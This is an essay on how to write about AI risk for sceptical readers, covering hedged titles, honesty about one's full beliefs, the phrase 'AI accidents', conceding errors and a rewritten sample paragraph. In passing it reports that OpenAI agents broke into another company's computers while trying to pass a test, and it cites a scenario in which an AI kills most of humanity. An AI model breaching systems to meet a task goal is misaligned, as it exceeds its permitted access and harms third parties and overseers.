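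Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the book still became a bestseller. Nobody can know how it would have done if every reviewer had praised it. Unanimous praise would also have required reviewers who put the risk at 10 per cent to endorse a near-certainty they thought false. They could honestly have started by agreeing that a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is reason enough to act, and then said that the authors are far too confident.

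The title's reach also had a drawback. Barnett and colleagues treated the book as the field's canonical case, so people who had never been certain of doom had to answer for its certainty. A title has little room for full qualification, but a short hedge adds few words and seems more likely to be repeated than a long one. Axios kept the "could" from Coxon's warning in its headline, while the separate reassurances about present models were mostly lost.

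### Sounding less strange

Cantor's essay was also the most academic of the four on AI, and readers disagreed about whether that worked too. One thought it would suit a good popular science magazine and that its mainstream tone might reassure people. Another called it "the 'respectable' essay" and stopped reading in the second paragraph.

Leaving out a belief raises a question of honesty, unlike choosing a tone. Campaigners have some reason to leave out extinction, because messages about jobs and children appeal to more people. A writer who is worried about jobs can honestly discuss them. It is different if the writer mainly fears extinction and hopes that readers won't notice. A reasonable test is whether readers would feel misled if they later learned everything the writer believed.

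Sceptics may well learn that a writer holds stranger beliefs than the ones he presents to them. Alexander's letter starts from the modest claim that each GPT is better than the last, but he had also co-written AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. Pinker opened his November essay with a passage from it in which an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander had never hidden the scenario, so Pinker could accuse him of believing something strange but not of concealing it.

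Retreating to a more respectable claim can look bad even when it is sincere. The Hinternet's essayist accuses AI's prophets of something close to a "motte-and-bailey" retreat, which means making a bold claim and falling back on a modest one when challenged. The essayist thinks the prophets used to predict malign intentions and now insist that intentions are irrelevant. The charge doesn't fit Yudkowsky well, since the essayist admits he never promoted the idea that machines were about to wake up. Writers can avoid the suspicion by stating both claims at the start and saying which one their argument depends on.

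In 2017 Lee Sharkey, who later became an AI safety researcher, proposed using the phrase "AI accidents" rather than "AI risk" when explaining the subject to outsiders. The phrase has an advantage because everybody knows that accidents can happen without malice, and even an engineer who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can want to prevent them.

The word "accident" also has drawbacks. It suggests something like a car crash, which is over quickly and leaves other people to clear up, whereas people worry most about a loss of control that nobody can reverse. It also excludes deliberate misuse and can sound like an excuse. Nobody intended the Hugging Face hack, for example, but OpenAI's own choices had made it easier. "Accident" is therefore useful for explaining why AI can cause harm without malice, but it is a poor name for the whole subject.

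### Admitting errors

Writers are often reluctant to admit mistakes, because an opponent can quote the admission. In the exchange between Pinker and Alexander, the mistakes were already public. Alexander could quote Pinker's old forecasts whether or not Pinker admitted to underestimating language models. Likewise, Pinker pointed out that AI 2027 had named 2027 as the single most likely year, and that it was six weeks away, though he added that the median dates were later. Admitting a mistake does little extra harm when anyone can look it up, and it lets the writer explain what went wrong before an opponent does.

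A writer can admit a specific error and keep the rest of their position. One blogger received hundreds of responses after announcing that they were no longer an AI doomer. They wrote in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* that the responses had changed their mind about one part of the argument and hardened their view of another. Marcus made a similar concession to an opponent when he said that he liked Coxon's thread for revealing what people at the AI companies think, but rejected its prediction. Concessions are most useful when they are this specific, because readers can't check a general one such as "I may be wrong about many things".

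### One paragraph, written twice

Here is a bad answer to the belief that an AI would have to be evil to harm people:

> You probably think an AI would have to be evil to hurt us. That's a childish idea from the movies. Every serious expert knows that a superintelligent AI will turn our bodies into paperclips without hating us at all. Anyone who still doubts this hasn't read the literature.

And here is a better one:

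> An AI can do harm without hating anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers while trying to pass a test. A task and a lack of effective limits were enough. Some researchers fear that a far more capable system could cause a catastrophe in much the same way. Others expect people to keep such systems under control, and this example doesn't show who is right.

The new version opens with the correct claim instead of a guess about what the reader believes. It still answers readers who believed that AI must be evil, without giving someone like Friedman a reason to stop reading.

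A writer can answer the misconception without insulting sceptics or mentioning movies. People can accept a correction and still keep the old picture in mind, so reminding them of the Terminator just before asking them to forget it makes little sense.

The paragraph uses the hack as its example, rather than the paperclip maximizer, because a sceptic can look up the hack. Singal uses the paperclip maximizer to explain that "malice is not necessary", and it does make the point, but it was also Pinker's first example of a preposterous scenario. The hack is a much smaller event than extinction, so the paragraph uses it only to show that harm doesn't require hatred.

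"Every serious expert knows" was false because experts disagree, and it would have been a poor argument even if most of them agreed. Friedman also complained that Cantor relied on important people's opinions, because an outsider can't tell whether a writer has picked only the convenient opinions. A writer who says "some researchers fear" reports the worry without asking readers to accept it on authority.

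"Will" has become "could", which is all that the argument supports.

The last sentence of the bad version treated every remaining doubt as ignorance. The new one allows for readers who understand the point about malice and still expect people to stay in control. It makes a weaker ending, and an editor might want to cut it, but without it the paragraph would imply that correcting the misconception settles the argument.
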